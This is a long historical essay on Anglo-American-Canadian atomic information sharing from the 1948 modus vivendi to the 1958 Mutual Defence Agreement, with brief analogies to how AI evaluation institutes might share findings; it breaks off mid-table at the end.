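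This was slow, but Lilienthal had a point. A heading such as "reactors" covers published physics as well as the drawings of a working plant, and an adviser with full discretion could have given away the drawings in good faith. For AI evaluations, the heading "cyberattacks" would be just as broad, covering both a one-sentence judgement about a model and a transcript containing working attack code. Somebody therefore has to decide item by item, and in 1948 that was the country that held the information. The country that wanted it had no right to reasons or to a reply by any particular date.

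In principle, the Committee could add an area simply by agreeing to the advisers' recommendation. The modus vivendi had no voting rule, and although the Americans held three of the six seats, the Committee would have been very unlikely to impose an area on a government that objected.

The Americans added conditions that the British had not agreed to. On 6 July 1948 the American members decided among themselves that the United States should not propose adding to the nine areas. If Britain asked formally, they would consider the request seriously, but only after discussing it with the congressional committees and settling arrangements with the Western Union, the new defence pact between Britain and four of its neighbours. Carpenter also opposed anything that would weaken the protection of secrets or reduce American supplies of ore. The next day Sir Gordon Munro, a British member, told the full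 Committee that he hoped the exchange would continue "with an accelerating tempo".

### Passing information to other countries

Under paragraph 7, the third-party rule, the governments agreed not to disclose classified atomic information to other governments, or to authorities or people in other countries, "without due prior consultation".

The duty to consult was weaker than the rule in the Quebec Agreement, which had required consent. A government that consulted its partners and heard them object could still go ahead, at least on paper. There was no deadline for replies and no procedure for settling disagreements. But the duty covered all classified information in the field, not only what a partner had supplied, so the United States had to consult Britain even before giving away a purely American secret. That made some sense because the three countries had worked on the same project during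 the war, and it was often hard to tell who had discovered what.

At the January meeting Lilienthal asked whether any of the three governments was already committed to give atomic information to anyone else, apart from Britain's proposals for the Commonwealth and one clause in the wartime uranium agreement with Belgium. The Committee agreed that none was. Under the Belgian clause, if the Americans and British used Congo ore to generate commercial power, Belgium would share in that use on equitable terms.

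Belgium soon tested how the partners would handle this. In March 1948 Marshall told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian prime minister, that commercial power was still a long way off, but he offered talks on using radioactive isotopes in research and medicine. He had also heard that Communists held executive positions in the Belgian research programme, and he asked about them. In July the Americans brought the proposed talks to the Committee, and Lilienthal promised to send its members an outline of topics. The consultation seems to have caused no difficulty, though the Committee could have faced more sensitive subjects than isotopes.

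Annex C covered Britain's cooperation with the Dominions, as the self-governing Commonwealth countries were called. Scientists from New Zealand, Australia and South Africa had worked on the British project during the war. Some had gone on to Harwell, and several were about to return to New Zealand, taking what they knew with them whether or not the Committee approved. Britain therefore asked its partners to recognise a list of subjects on which it could cooperate with these three countries. Its stated reasons were to secure the information that the returning scientists already held and to improve cooperation over uranium ore.

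The list was tailored to its recipients. South Africa would get help with beneficiation, which concentrates an ore before the metal is chemically extracted. Britain could discuss extraction from low-grade ores, but only the kinds found locally. The Dominions could learn how to detect nuclear explosions and run the recording stations. New Zealand would get the design of GLEEP, a small graphite reactor at Harwell, and general experience of using it for research. According to the annex, New Zealand would effectively have the design anyway once its staff returned home in early 1948.

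Britain attached two conditions. The governments had to adopt common standards for keeping the information secure, and transmission was "subject to the principle of current usability". The annex does not define this principle, but the list makes it fairly clear that a recipient would get only what it could use at the time. South Africa could learn about treating ore because it had ore to treat. A country with no large reactor planned would have to wait for the details of one, even if it expected to need them in ten years.

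Current usability was probably the best idea in the 1948 papers. It tied each disclosure to actual work, which made requests easier to check and stopped recipients from accumulating secrets that somebody could steal. Its drawback was that a country often needs information before it starts a project, to decide whether the project is worth starting. If the supplier decides what is "usable", it can hold back the recipient's programme by withholding information, then cite the lack of a programme as a reason to withhold more.

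Canada was outside this scheme. Annex C refers to arrangements that "already exist" between Britain and Canada and does not change them. This seems slightly inconsistent with the cancellations in paragraph 1, but the officials presumably regarded the Canadian arrangements as working practice.

### Four tiers of information

The drafters did not speak of tiers, but together the papers of December and January divided atomic information into classes with different rules.

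| Tier | Examples | Who could receive it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassifiable | Topics that the 1947 guide listed for immediate declassification | The three partners and the Dominions, then the public | Agreement that the topic was safe to release |
| Shareable in listed areas | Detection, isotopes, power reactors | The United States, Britain and Canada | An area on the Committee's list, and national clearance of each topic |
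| Shareable onward | Ore treatment, detection stations, the GLEEP design | The Dominions, in some cases a single one | Recognition by the Committee, common security standards and current usability |
| Withheld | Bomb design | No partner under the 1948 arrangement | A new area and clearance under national law |

The declassifiable tier came from the Washington conference of 14–16 November 1947, where the British scientists had made their moderate requests. The three countries drew up a Proposed Declassification Guide there, and two of its sections listed the topics for immediate release. The countries needed a common guide because they held many of the same secrets. If Canada published a fact, the Americans could no longer usefully keep it classified, and no later agreement could make it secret again.

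When the Committee discussed a public statement in July 1948, Hume Wrong, the Canadian ambassador, asked his colleagues not to use the term "Declassification Guide" because people might think that much more information was to come.

A single subject could fall into more than one tier. Detection was an area for all three partners, while the Commonwealth entry specifically mentioned the operation of recording stations. Within reactor information, New Zealand could have the design of GLEEP, a small reactor, but the Americans kept information about the plutonium plants to themselves. The level of detail and the recipient therefore mattered at least as much as the subject heading, and the text left most decisions about them to officials.

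### How one government could stop the flow

A government that wanted to stop sharing did not need the end date or the withdrawal clause that the arrangement lacked.

The simplest way for the United States to restrict the exchange was to stop clearing topics. Under paragraph 6 the governments had promised to cooperate in an area, but not to share any particular fact within it, so the United States broke no agreement if the Commission told its adviser not to answer a question. It could also leave a request unanswered indefinitely instead of refusing it, and the British would find it hard to tell whether the Commission was reconsidering its policy or was just short of staff.

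National law gave each government another way to limit its commitment. The partners had agreed to cooperate only as far as their laws allowed, including any changes to those laws after January 1948. If Congress had tightened the 1946 Act, or the Commission's lawyers had read it more strictly, the exchange would have shrunk without a breach or any negotiation. Britain and Canada had the same freedom under their own laws, but the American statute caused the most concern.

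Lovett's national security test could also produce a different answer when the facts changed. In July 1948, after its staff returned from England convinced that the British were making plutonium for weapons, the Commission asked to see the Secretaries of State and Defense to discuss what this meant for future cooperation. Lovett and Carpenter thought that existing arrangements should continue, and the arrangements stayed in place. But the Americans discussed this alone, a day before they met the British and Canadians, and the published minutes of that second meeting do not mention it. If Lovett had taken the opposite view, the British might have learned of it only when they stopped getting replies.

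The form of the arrangement made it even easier for a government to change its mind. The three representatives had stated only what their governments intended, and a government can change its intentions without withdrawing from a treaty or asking a legislature. While hardly anyone knew of the exchange, a minister could also end it without having to defend the decision in public. Lovett had talked in December of a joint communiqué, but by July the governments had still announced nothing. Wrong warned that a sudden announcement could shock friendly countries, and the Committee decided to mention the exchange unobtrusively in speeches at some later date.

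Self-interest kept the Americans from cutting Britain off. They wanted uranium and British help in the coming negotiations with South Africa. They also stood to lose technical knowledge. *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program*, an American government paper written after Britain's first bomb test in 1952, lists what the exchange had brought in or might bring in. British information had greatly helped American intelligence work on krypton, a gas that escapes when a country dissolves used reactor fuel to recover plutonium. Data from the British test might help the Americans interpret debris from Soviet explosions. The paper also warns that withholding reactor technology would push other countries, including Belgium with its Congo ore, to develop it elsewhere. The paper dwells on the benefits because it was arguing for more cooperation, but its examples are specific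 enough to suggest that the United States would have lost something by ending the exchange.

No government could take back what its partners had already learned. The modus vivendi did not require anyone to return documents, and returning them would not have erased what a New Zealander who had worked on GLEEP knew. The governments also did not say whether the duty to consult in paragraph 7 would continue after the arrangement ended. They had already cancelled the stricter promise in the Quebec Agreement. If one government had withdrawn, the others could have argued that they were free to pass on its secrets, and it would have had to rely on their secrecy laws and goodwill.

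## How the exchange worked, 1948–1950: useful contacts, disputed boundaries and spies

The exchange started within weeks of the January meeting. On 19 February 1948 James Fisk, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of research, asked the commissioners to begin with subjects that seemed safe: extraction chemistry, power reactor design, health and safety, and experience with low-power research reactors. They agreed. Two days later, according to the Department of Energy history, Fisk and F. Neville Woodward, who directed the British scientific mission in Washington, arranged for three American reactor specialists to tour British atomic sites that spring. Woodward also proposed sending a Harwell physicist to Brookhaven, a new laboratory on Long Island.

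### The American visit to Harwell

The three visitors were Walter Zinn, director of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, George Weil of the Commission's reactor branch, and Charles Wende, an engineer at Hanford. They reached Harwell on 30 May and spent the next few days there and at Risley, the headquarters for British atomic production.

Their visit came under Area 8, the design of natural-uranium reactors whose power "is not wasted". But when the British described the reactors they planned to build, Zinn saw that the design favoured plutonium over electricity. He asked why, in that case, they did not copy the proven Hanford reactors. Cockcroft explained the technical reasons for choosing a gas-cooled design and admitted that Britain did want plutonium.

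Zinn was startled, though the British had hardly kept this secret. In March a British diplomat had told the State Department that his government was developing atomic weapons, and in May the Minister of Defence had said so in Parliament. The paperwork for the uranium settlement even stated the reactors' purpose. In *British Plutonium Production*, Bush put the Americans' "discovery" in quotation marks and reminded Forrestal that the whole Combined Policy Committee had received an estimate of British ore needs based on two air-cooled reactors "for the production of plutonium". The diplomats and the officials who divided the ore had known for months, but apparently nobody had told the reactor specialists before sending them to England.

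The visit was a success as an exchange of information. According to State Department minutes of the Committee's July meeting, Lilienthal expressed thanks for the hospitality and said he was pleased with how much the British had made available. The visitors also came home impressed by British abilities, which alarmed Lewis Strauss more than the plutonium did. He had known since March that Britain wanted a bomb, and a report from three American experts now suggested that it could build one.

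### The Cyril Smith episode

On 30 June the Commissioners discussed whether to begin exchanges on the "fundamental properties of reactor materials", another of the nine areas, which included the basic metallurgy of reactor fuels and structural metals. Strauss objected. He divided the knowledge needed for a bomb into nuclear principles, production technology and weapon design. The American government had published much of the knowledge of nuclear principles in 1945, and he thought the proposal would give away a good deal of the production technology. He also believed that each side should receive information of equal value, and he asked what Britain could offer in return for help in making plutonium.

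His colleagues answered that the Canadians, who had no weapons programme, needed the information too, and that any reactor produces plutonium. On 8 July Lilienthal and two other Commissioners approved the subject over Strauss's dissent.

By then Fisk was already arranging a discussion under this heading. In April he had told Cyril Smith, a British-born metallurgist who had helped prepare plutonium for the wartime bomb, that plutonium metallurgy was among the topics under consideration. Smith was about to take his family to Europe and offered to stop at Harwell to discuss it. Both men understood the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" to exclude its use in weapons, since the metal also showed promise as a reactor fuel. But plutonium changes its internal structure more often than any other metal as it heats and cools, and engineers have to understand those changes to shape either a fuel element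 or the core of a bomb.

The paper that Fisk gave the Commissioners referred to uranium fuels and fuels of "other fissionable material", which included plutonium under the Atomic Energy Act, but it did not mention plutonium by name. Lilienthal had wanted a military opinion on the proposal. Bush replied on 15 June that the Commission should handle the nonmilitary parts of the exchange and the armed services the military parts. This gave little guidance on plutonium, which had both military and nonmilitary uses. When the British mission asked permission for Smith to discuss a list of topics, a Commission official marked the plutonium item in red pencil for Fisk. On 26 July, after consulting Carroll Wilson, the general manager, Fisk authorised the discussion.

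Strauss first saw the authorisation on 12 August. Most of the Commission was on holiday or travelling, and he went straight to Sumner Pike, the acting chairman. Pike telephoned Robert Bacher, the physicist on the Commission, who agreed the letter was unwise. Pike then tried to reach Smith by transatlantic telephone and cable.

That same morning Hickenlooper and Vandenberg were at the Pentagon complaining to Forrestal that the exchange had expanded beyond recognition. Hickenlooper had thought the British were developing industrial power. Bush and Donald Carpenter, Forrestal's deputy for atomic matters, defended the exchange and British good faith but conceded that the plutonium letter was a mistake. Vandenberg asked bitterly whether somebody now had to double-check everything the Commission did.

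Smith, meanwhile, was touring Scotland and the Lake District by car, and Pike's messages piled up at Smith's sister's house near Birmingham. Smith returned there on 13 August and took a call from Pike before he had been to Harwell. He visited Harwell on 2 September and presumably didn't discuss plutonium, since Pike had been calling to stop that discussion.

Fisk had read the heading correctly, because plutonium is a reactor material. Strauss was also right that plutonium metallurgy would help the British make a bomb, but wrong to suggest that they had hidden their intentions. The governments had agreed on a subject and the Commissioners had approved it, but neither had written down which facts within it were off limits. Fisk therefore settled the most sensitive question himself, in a letter about one man's travel plans. Two AI institutes that agreed to share "methods for testing biological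 knowledge" could have the same quarrel if one of them thought this included the prompts that had got past a model's safeguards.

### The exchange after August 1948

Carpenter arranged for the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the armed services in dealings with the Commission, to hear of every future contact. In October Ralph Johnson, who had taken over the exchange, asked the Commissioners for guidance before a meeting of the three countries' scientific advisers. The Commissioners told him to wait for the State and Defense Departments' views. In the summer of 1949 Zinn refused to discuss classified subjects with any British visitor until somebody clarified the rules.

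The Commissioners could not agree on their own rules for the exchange. In February 1949 Lilienthal offered to suspend exchange in any area that even one Commissioner thought improper. This would have given Strauss a veto, but he declined it because he did not want to set a precedent. Gordon Dean, who joined the Commission that year, accepted that helping Britain might serve American security, but he thought the 1946 Act still prohibited the exchange of any information with industrial significance. That reading would have ruled out much of the exchange the areas were meant to allow.

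Congress also wanted to know more, and in autumn 1949 the Commission approved an account of four and a half months of technical cooperation as an appendix to its regular report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A log of the drafts is in ICAAD's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1949), part of a collection of declassified nuclear papers.

In early September 1948, on Attlee's instructions, the British proposed also exchanging information on atomic weapons. Carpenter had already told Woodward in August that weapons were out of the question, and he now added that some Americans feared that secrets given to Britain might reach Moscow. Woodward vigorously rejected this, pointing out that Britain had invited the Americans more than once to inspect its security precautions and that they had not yet come. The Joint Chiefs recommended against going beyond the January arrangement,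 and at the end of the month Lovett advised patience.

On 21 August, nine days after Strauss found the letter, Lilienthal announced in New York that the three governments were cooperating "in certain limited areas", although he knew by then that the exchange was in serious trouble. The Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, carried the story in *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (1948), which cited the Associated Press as saying that the consultations did not include weapons.

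A year later the partners reviewed the exchange. Sir Oliver Franks, the British ambassador, called it slow, cumbersome and incomplete. Hume Wrong, his Canadian counterpart, said Canadian scientists had benefited considerably, though he too saw room for improvement. Cockcroft said the information had certainly been helpful, but he was worried that the exchange was shrinking. It had never begun in some areas the governments had approved. Bacher promised to administer the exchange more quickly but said he and his colleagues could not change the approved areas without permission from Congress.

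### Detecting the Soviet test

Detection started slowly, but it produced the clearest success of the period in September 1949, fourteen months after Carpenter apologized to the Committee.

In early September 1949 an American monitoring aircraft collected radioactive debris over the north Pacific. As the debris drifted east towards the Atlantic, the Americans alerted the British. The Royal Air Force sent aircraft from Northern Ireland and Gibraltar to take samples, which scientists at Harwell analysed. By 13 September the analysts were increasingly certain that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, and Truman announced the explosion on the 23rd.

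The subject suited the partnership because both countries badly wanted the answer and neither had to hand over plant drawings to get it. The debris was moving across the hemisphere, so aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic were more useful than a larger number on one side. Each country could also check the other's conclusion against samples it had collected itself, which was reassuring when the conclusion was so unwelcome.

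British information continued to help American intelligence after this. Besides the work on krypton, *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program* mentions British technical data that helped assess whether the Soviet Union had uranium-235, the other material used in bombs.

### The talks on a joint programme

American officials had been looking for a replacement for the modus vivendi since January 1949, when a group from the State Department, the armed services and the Commission met in Princeton. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, hosted the meeting. The group favoured complete exchange, including weapons, provided that the partners chose sites for their plants on strategic grounds, which everyone understood to mean in North America. Nobody there wanted to keep the arrangement as it was or to try to stop the British programme.

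A paper sent to Truman in March turned this into policy. Large plants and weapons factories would be in the United States and Canada as far as practicable, and the British and Canadian programmes together would need no more than a tenth of the available ore. Truman approved it, but Congress was harder to persuade. When he invited its leaders to Blair House on 14 July, Vandenberg complained that the United States was bailing out the British yet again. Lilienthal replied that if the Congo ore went back to an equal split, bomb production would slow down within three months. The hearing six days later went so badly that Acheson never managed to read out the American position. The administration then agreed to begin the talks and keep the Joint Committee informed.

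The talks opened on 20 September, when some participants already knew about the Soviet test. On the 24th Cockcroft asked for a complete British programme with no barriers to exchange, and suggested that the two countries might share a weapons test site. The Canadians wanted full cooperation in everything except weapons. The first round ended on 30 September with an important agreement, recorded in that day's State Department minutes, that there would be enough ore for an expanded American programme, the Canadian programme, and a British one with two plutonium reactors and a small uranium enrichment plant. Franks added that the British part was a statement of fact and did not commit his government. In November Attlee told the House of Commons that the talks had made "good progress" (Hansard, 1949).

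During the recess, three Americans, including Arneson, inspected the British programme. They concluded that two reactors were too far advanced to stop, but Britain could still cancel a third.

When the talks resumed on 28 November, Britain still wanted to make bombs at home and keep some ready for use under its own control. Wilson replied on 2 December, and Arneson (1949) sent the British his reply in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee*. Wilson argued that the United States had learned a great deal about weapons since the war and had built large plants that could quickly apply a new idea to many bombs. British scientists would therefore add more to the common strength by joining the American programme than by spending several years building their own facilities. William Penney, who led the British work on the bomb, told the Americans that this would be logical if the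 two countries were one.

Penney and Cockcroft took the suggestions to London. While Washington waited for a reply, Wrong, the Canadian ambassador, acted as go-between. He thought that he, Acheson and Franks, the British ambassador, could look for an agreement without getting lost in technical details, as Acheson noted in the Truman Library's *Memorandum for Messrs. Arneson and Fisher* (1949). Franks delivered the British answer on 29 December.

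| | American suggestions, 2 December 1949 | British reply, 29 December 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Full exchange, with no closed areas | Full collaboration, including on weapons |
| Plants in Britain | Two reactors, chemical processing, and research at Harwell | Two production reactors and a low-enrichment plant, with freedom to vary the programme within Britain's ore allocation |
| Weapons work | British and Canadian scientists would join the American programme; Britain could make components if this did not harm the joint effort | Britain would integrate its staff and programme, with the next three years in mind, but could continue its own weapon development if it still sent enough people |
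| Finished bombs | American bombs in return for British plutonium | The same trade, with a limited number stored in Britain and the rest in Canada at Britain's disposal |

The two sides were closer than they had been at any time since the war. Britain offered to put much of its bomb programme into a joint effort, and the United States offered the weapons information it had refused since 1945. But the Commissioners disliked the three-year horizon, which suggested that Britain might take what it learned and leave, and Strauss complained that the reply did not mention common war plans.

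Arneson and Adrian Fisher, the State Department's legal adviser, were more hopeful. On 18 January 1950 they wrote that the British had come close to the American position on weapons, and that the main difficulty was that Britain wanted to be free to build more plants. They thought the American case on this point was weak. "Information is valuable only if the recipient is in a position to use it," they wrote, and they saw little sense in offering Britain industrial knowledge while forbidding the plants it would need to apply it. This was the problem with current usability, the rule that Britain had applied to the Dominions in 1948 and was now subject to itself.

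### Fuchs and Maclean

On the morning of 2 February 1950 the Commission approved an exchange with Britain on purifying zirconium, a metal used in reactors. At the same meeting Strauss told his colleagues privately that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to espionage. Fuchs was a German-born British physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos during the war and by then held a senior post at Harwell. British police arrested him that day.

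Three of the Commissioners had received some warning. At a November meeting, during the recess in the talks, Wilson had pointed out an FBI letter about a British investigation into a case of atomic espionage. Having to explain a confessed spy to Congress was very different, and the talks on a joint programme went no further. The nine areas survived, as did the uranium settlement, which the governments had just renewed for 1950 on much the same terms.

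Fuchs did his worst damage before the modus vivendi existed. In 1945 he passed the Soviet Union bomb designs that he had learned at Los Alamos under the wartime agreements. The 1948 exchange excluded weapon design, so he could have learned little about it that way. But he attended the November 1947 declassification conference in Washington with the British delegation, where he could see what the three countries still wanted to keep secret. He could also have read American reactor information that reached Harwell from the spring of 1948. By his own account, he stopped meeting his Soviet contacts early in 1949, so he had about a year to pass any of this on.

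Harwell was also where Cyril Smith had planned to discuss plutonium. Strauss had warned Forrestal in July 1948 that information might leak from Britain, and the risk was greater than he knew. But cancelling Smith's discussion could not undo the main losses, because the Soviet Union had already obtained those secrets from Los Alamos.

Donald Maclean, the diplomat who told the State Department about the British bomb in March 1948, was better placed to betray the arrangement itself. He had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s. He was one of the six officials who drafted the principles of cooperation in December 1947, and he then sat in the Committee's joint secretariat, which prepared its business and kept its minutes. He left Washington later in 1948, before the talks on a joint programme, and fled to Moscow in 1951.

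Maclean was not a scientist, but he could have supplied the text of the modus vivendi, the list of nine areas, the Committee's reports on buying uranium in South Africa and, most importantly, the ore figures. The American negotiators had submitted high and low estimates of their ore needs, and the difference depended on how many reactors were running at Hanford and how intensively the Oak Ridge plants were operating. A Soviet analyst with those tables could have estimated how much bomb material the United States was making. Marshall had refused to let the Belgians publish the wartime uranium agreements because he feared this kind of estimate. It is less certain which papers Maclean handed over, and as an embassy official he also saw a great deal that had nothing to do with the Committee.

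Every topic in the technical exchange needed national clearance, so a scientist needed permission to discuss even one metal. After August 1948, the military also oversaw every contact. These controls did not apply to the people who ran the arrangement, and the secretariat routinely handled figures from which an enemy could have worked out American bomb production.

Britain tightened its vetting afterwards. According to committee minutes published by ICAAD, Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, reported that the British now fully investigated the backgrounds of new applicants and had agreed to do the same for everyone already in the programme. He still thought exchanges with Britain would be very difficult "in the present atmosphere", and possibly exchanges with Canada too, where the Americans were losing goodwill for lack of them.

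### Judgements on the arrangement

Historians disagree about how much Fuchs changed. In the traditional account, he wrecked an agreement that was nearly complete, and the timing supports this. Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, who wrote the Department of Energy history, agree that his confession ended hope of a joint programme, but they think close cooperation was doubtful anyway because the Smith episode had increased Congress's distrust of the Commission and given the military more say. Their reading seems better, since Congress had yet to approve anything, the Commissioners disliked the British reply, and Britain still ultimately wanted its own bombs. But the Soviet test had made Congress friendlier than at any time since 1946, and Fuchs's confession ended that goodwill.

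Verdicts on the exchange tend to follow nationality. Arneson, who was satisfied with the uranium terms, blamed the 1946 Act for American caution over information. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, saw the arrangement as a disappointment for Britain. Raymond Blackburn, an independent MP who had left the Labour Party the year before, took a bleaker view in Parliament in 1951, calling the whole postwar atomic relationship "a very sad and sorry one" (Hansard, 1951). He had not seen the secret papers, but Cockcroft, who had inside knowledge of the exchange, had made a similar but milder complaint.

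The arrangement partly met its modest aims. It sent ore to the United States, brought scientists into each other's laboratories and kept open a channel that was useful when the Soviet Union tested its bomb. But after one summer the technical exchange was shrinking.

It is harder to say whether the limits of the modus vivendi slowed the British bomb or encouraged it. Attlee's ministers had decided to build the bomb a year before the agreement, so its limits cannot have caused that decision. British engineers had to solve problems that the Americans had already solved, which must have slowed them. The hope of better terms probably delayed them a little more, because in the spring of 1949 British officials told the State Department that they were holding back decisions about their own programme until they knew what the Americans would offer.

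But the fullest cooperation on offer would have delayed a British-made bomb further. Penney and Cockcroft told Wilson in December 1949 that accepting the American plan meant postponing Britain's own weapon. When the talks failed, the British were free to carry on, and they no longer depended on American help. In September 1949 their delegation had said that Britain had the resources and information to build and test atomic weapons by itself, and in October 1952 it did so.

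## How later atomic agreements widened the exchange, 1951–1958

When the talks on a joint programme failed, Britain and Canada still had only the nine areas of 1948, and the exchange in those areas kept shrinking. *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, circulated in December 1953, includes a survey of what remained, prepared by a committee under Arneson. Six areas were active. The partners had started work on power reactors and then abandoned it, and had discussed opening another area, the properties of the elements, for five years without agreement. The Americans now also refused to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium, the subject that had caused the Cyril Smith quarrel.

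Officials could not easily add to the nine areas of exchange, because Acheson had assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1949 that the exchange would not grow beyond them. Any real expansion would have to come from Congress.

### The 1951 amendment

The first change in the law came in 1951, when the Atomic Energy Commission needed to exchange information with Canada on processing feed materials, the refined uranium that goes into reactors and enrichment plants. The nine areas did not cover this, and the Commission doubted that the 1946 ban on industrial exchange allowed a new arrangement. It took the problem to the Joint Committee, which sponsored an amendment that Congress passed in October.

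Under the amendment, the Commission could share restricted data on refining, reactor development and the production of fissionable materials, along with related research. In principle, that included the plutonium plants Attlee had asked about in 1946. No arrangement could cover the design or fabrication of weapons, and each one needed a series of approvals. The Commissioners had to decide unanimously that American security "would be substantially promoted and would not be endangered", which gave each of them the veto that Strauss had declined in 1949. They also had to find the recipient's security standards adequate. The National Security Council then made a written recommendation, the President made a written finding, and the Joint Committee had thirty days, with Congress in session, to consider the arrangement.

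By the end of 1953 the Commission had completed two exchanges this way, one with Canada and one with Britain. Lay's survey called the procedure cumbersome and useless in an emergency. Officials also had to define the data narrowly in advance, which is hard to do before talking to a partner about what it knows and needs.

The Joint Committee said that the amendment did not affect the existing exchange with Britain and Canada. This gave the modus vivendi the congressional endorsement it had lacked in 1948, but only for the areas it already covered.

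### The 1954 Act and the agreements of 1955

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, and Dwight Eisenhower became president three months later. Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act was a terrible law and told Congress it was obsolete. In December 1953 he approved a policy of telling allies more about the effects of atomic weapons, their use in battle and Soviet capabilities. NATO officers had been planning around a standard 20-kiloton bomb, an assumption American officials considered unrealistic.

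The policy paper stated the motives openly. Better-informed allies could plan their own defence and would keep supplying uranium. They might also support the United States in a crisis, giving it "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons as required". The officials assumed that much of what they shared would leak to the Soviet Union, so they continued to withhold weapon designs and stockpile figures from every ally, including Britain.

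The 1946 Act was too rigid for this policy because the Commission could remove information from the restricted category only if it was safe to publish. As the survey pointed out, declassifying a fact made it available to enemies as well as allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Commission and the Defense Department take data on the military use of weapons out of the restricted category and protect it as ordinary defence information. It also replaced the flat ban on industrial exchange. Under the provision now in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, restricted data could not go to other nations "except as authorized" by a separate section on international cooperation.

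That section, numbered 144, had one part for civil subjects and another for military ones. The UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1955) reprints the military part, which let the Defense Department share what an ally needed for defence plans, for training, and for judging an enemy's atomic capabilities. The department could not share weapon designs, but it could share external characteristics such as "size, weight and shape" if these revealed nothing important about the nuclear components. This exception was useful to both air forces because Eisenhower and Churchill had discussed letting British aircraft carry American bombs in wartime, and engineers needed a bomb's dimensions to fit it to an aircraft.

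Britain and the United States signed a civil agreement and a military one on 15 June 1955. Harold Macmillan, the Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that both had to lie before Congress for thirty working days (Hansard, 1955). Under the military agreement, each government would supply "from time to time" whatever information it "deems necessary" for the three purposes, so Britain still had no right to any particular information. Canada signed a similar agreement the same day, and the NATO countries signed one a week later (UK Government, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, 1956).

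Even a president who favored sharing could not go far beyond the statute. In June 1956 the administration agreed to share submarine propulsion technology with Britain. The Joint Committee questioned whether the 1954 Act permitted this and whether British security was good enough, and Eisenhower withdrew the offer as the presidential election approached.

### Suez, Sputnik and the 1958 amendment

That autumn Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, against Eisenhower's wishes, and relations with Washington reached a low point. Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957 and set about repairing the relationship. When he met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March, the president raised the possibility of basing American missiles in Britain.

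On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shook many Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower within a week, urging that the two countries pool their resources, and went to Washington later that month. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the law. The two leaders also set up a study group on atomic cooperation under Sir Edwin Plowden, head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, and Lewis Strauss, by now the Commission's chairman. Strauss had opposed sharing much less than this in 1948, but Plowden helped win him over.

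Eisenhower wanted discretion to cooperate with all the NATO allies. Congress gave him less, adding a condition that limited weapons information to countries with substantial programmes of their own. He signed the amendment on 2 July 1958. It is part of section 144, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, and a country has to satisfy several requirements before it can receive data on atomic weapons:

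- The information must be "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability".
- The country must have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
- It must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement.
- The President must determine that sharing the data will promote American security and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to it.

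Congress now let the President approve an exchange that posed some risk to American security, whereas in 1951 he had to find that it would pose none. The requirement that information be "necessary to improve" a capability resembles the 1948 principle of current usability. But the substantial-progress test was stricter than that principle, because the recipient also had to have done much of the work already.

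The Act did not define "substantial progress". The Joint Committee explained in its report on the bill that a few test explosions would not be enough, and that a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. According to a July 1958 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, senators made clear in debate that only Britain would qualify for the time being, but critics objected that a later administration could interpret the phrase loosely. Senator Clinton Anderson had the same condition extended to the non-nuclear parts of weapons.

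Congress also kept a say over each agreement. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, describes a sixty-day waiting period during which the two houses could veto a military agreement. Ramey, who ran the Joint Committee's staff, saw a problem with this because most members could not see the secret details and had to rely on the committee to tell them as much as security allowed.

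### Did Britain earn its access?

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement followed on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment. A common explanation is that Britain gained American secrets by proving it could do without them. The wording of the law supports this, and so does the agreement, in which the two governments declare that both "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Such a rule also made sense, because helping a country improve bombs it already has does not create a new nuclear power, and that country probably has something to offer in return.

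At the first meetings, in late August 1958, the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven of theirs. The Commission told the Joint Committee that some British advances would benefit the United States. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that the British had gained two years of knowledge.

The dates fit the explanation less well. Britain had a working bomb in 1952, yet Eisenhower's officials withheld weapon designs from it in 1953, and Congress did the same in 1954. Eisenhower made the 1957 promise in late October, before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test on 8 November, so the promise was not a reward for that bomb. Earlier tests in the series had failed. The successful test must have helped the bill through Congress, but Eisenhower had already decided to ask for it.

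Sputnik explains the timing much better. The Joint Committee had worried for a decade about secrets leaking from Britain to the Soviet Union, but such leaks mattered less once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead. The Americans also wanted sites for Thor, a missile that could reach Soviet targets from Britain but not from the United States. Britain therefore had missile sites to trade as well as scientific results, much as it had uranium to trade in 1948. Eisenhower had wanted to relax the law since 1953, and Macmillan had repaired enough of the damage from Suez for the two men to take advantage of the alarm over Sputnik.

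Britain also needed American help more than the explanation implies. It could make hydrogen bombs, but it wanted American designs because they would save millions of pounds and an international ban on testing might stop it from developing its own. It soon adopted an American warhead design for its Yellow Sun bomb, which cut the cost of each from £1.2 million to £500,000, and it became heavily dependent on the United States.

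Britain's own programme was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Congress loosened the law because of Sputnik and the missile bases, and Britain was the only ally that could take full advantage because it had its own bombs.

### The informal and statutory arrangements compared

The 1958 agreement (UK Government, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1958) differs from the modus vivendi most in its legal form. Who decides what to share changed the least.

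| | Modus vivendi, 1948 | Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statements in a committee's minutes, within the existing law | A formal agreement under an amended law, reviewed by Congress |
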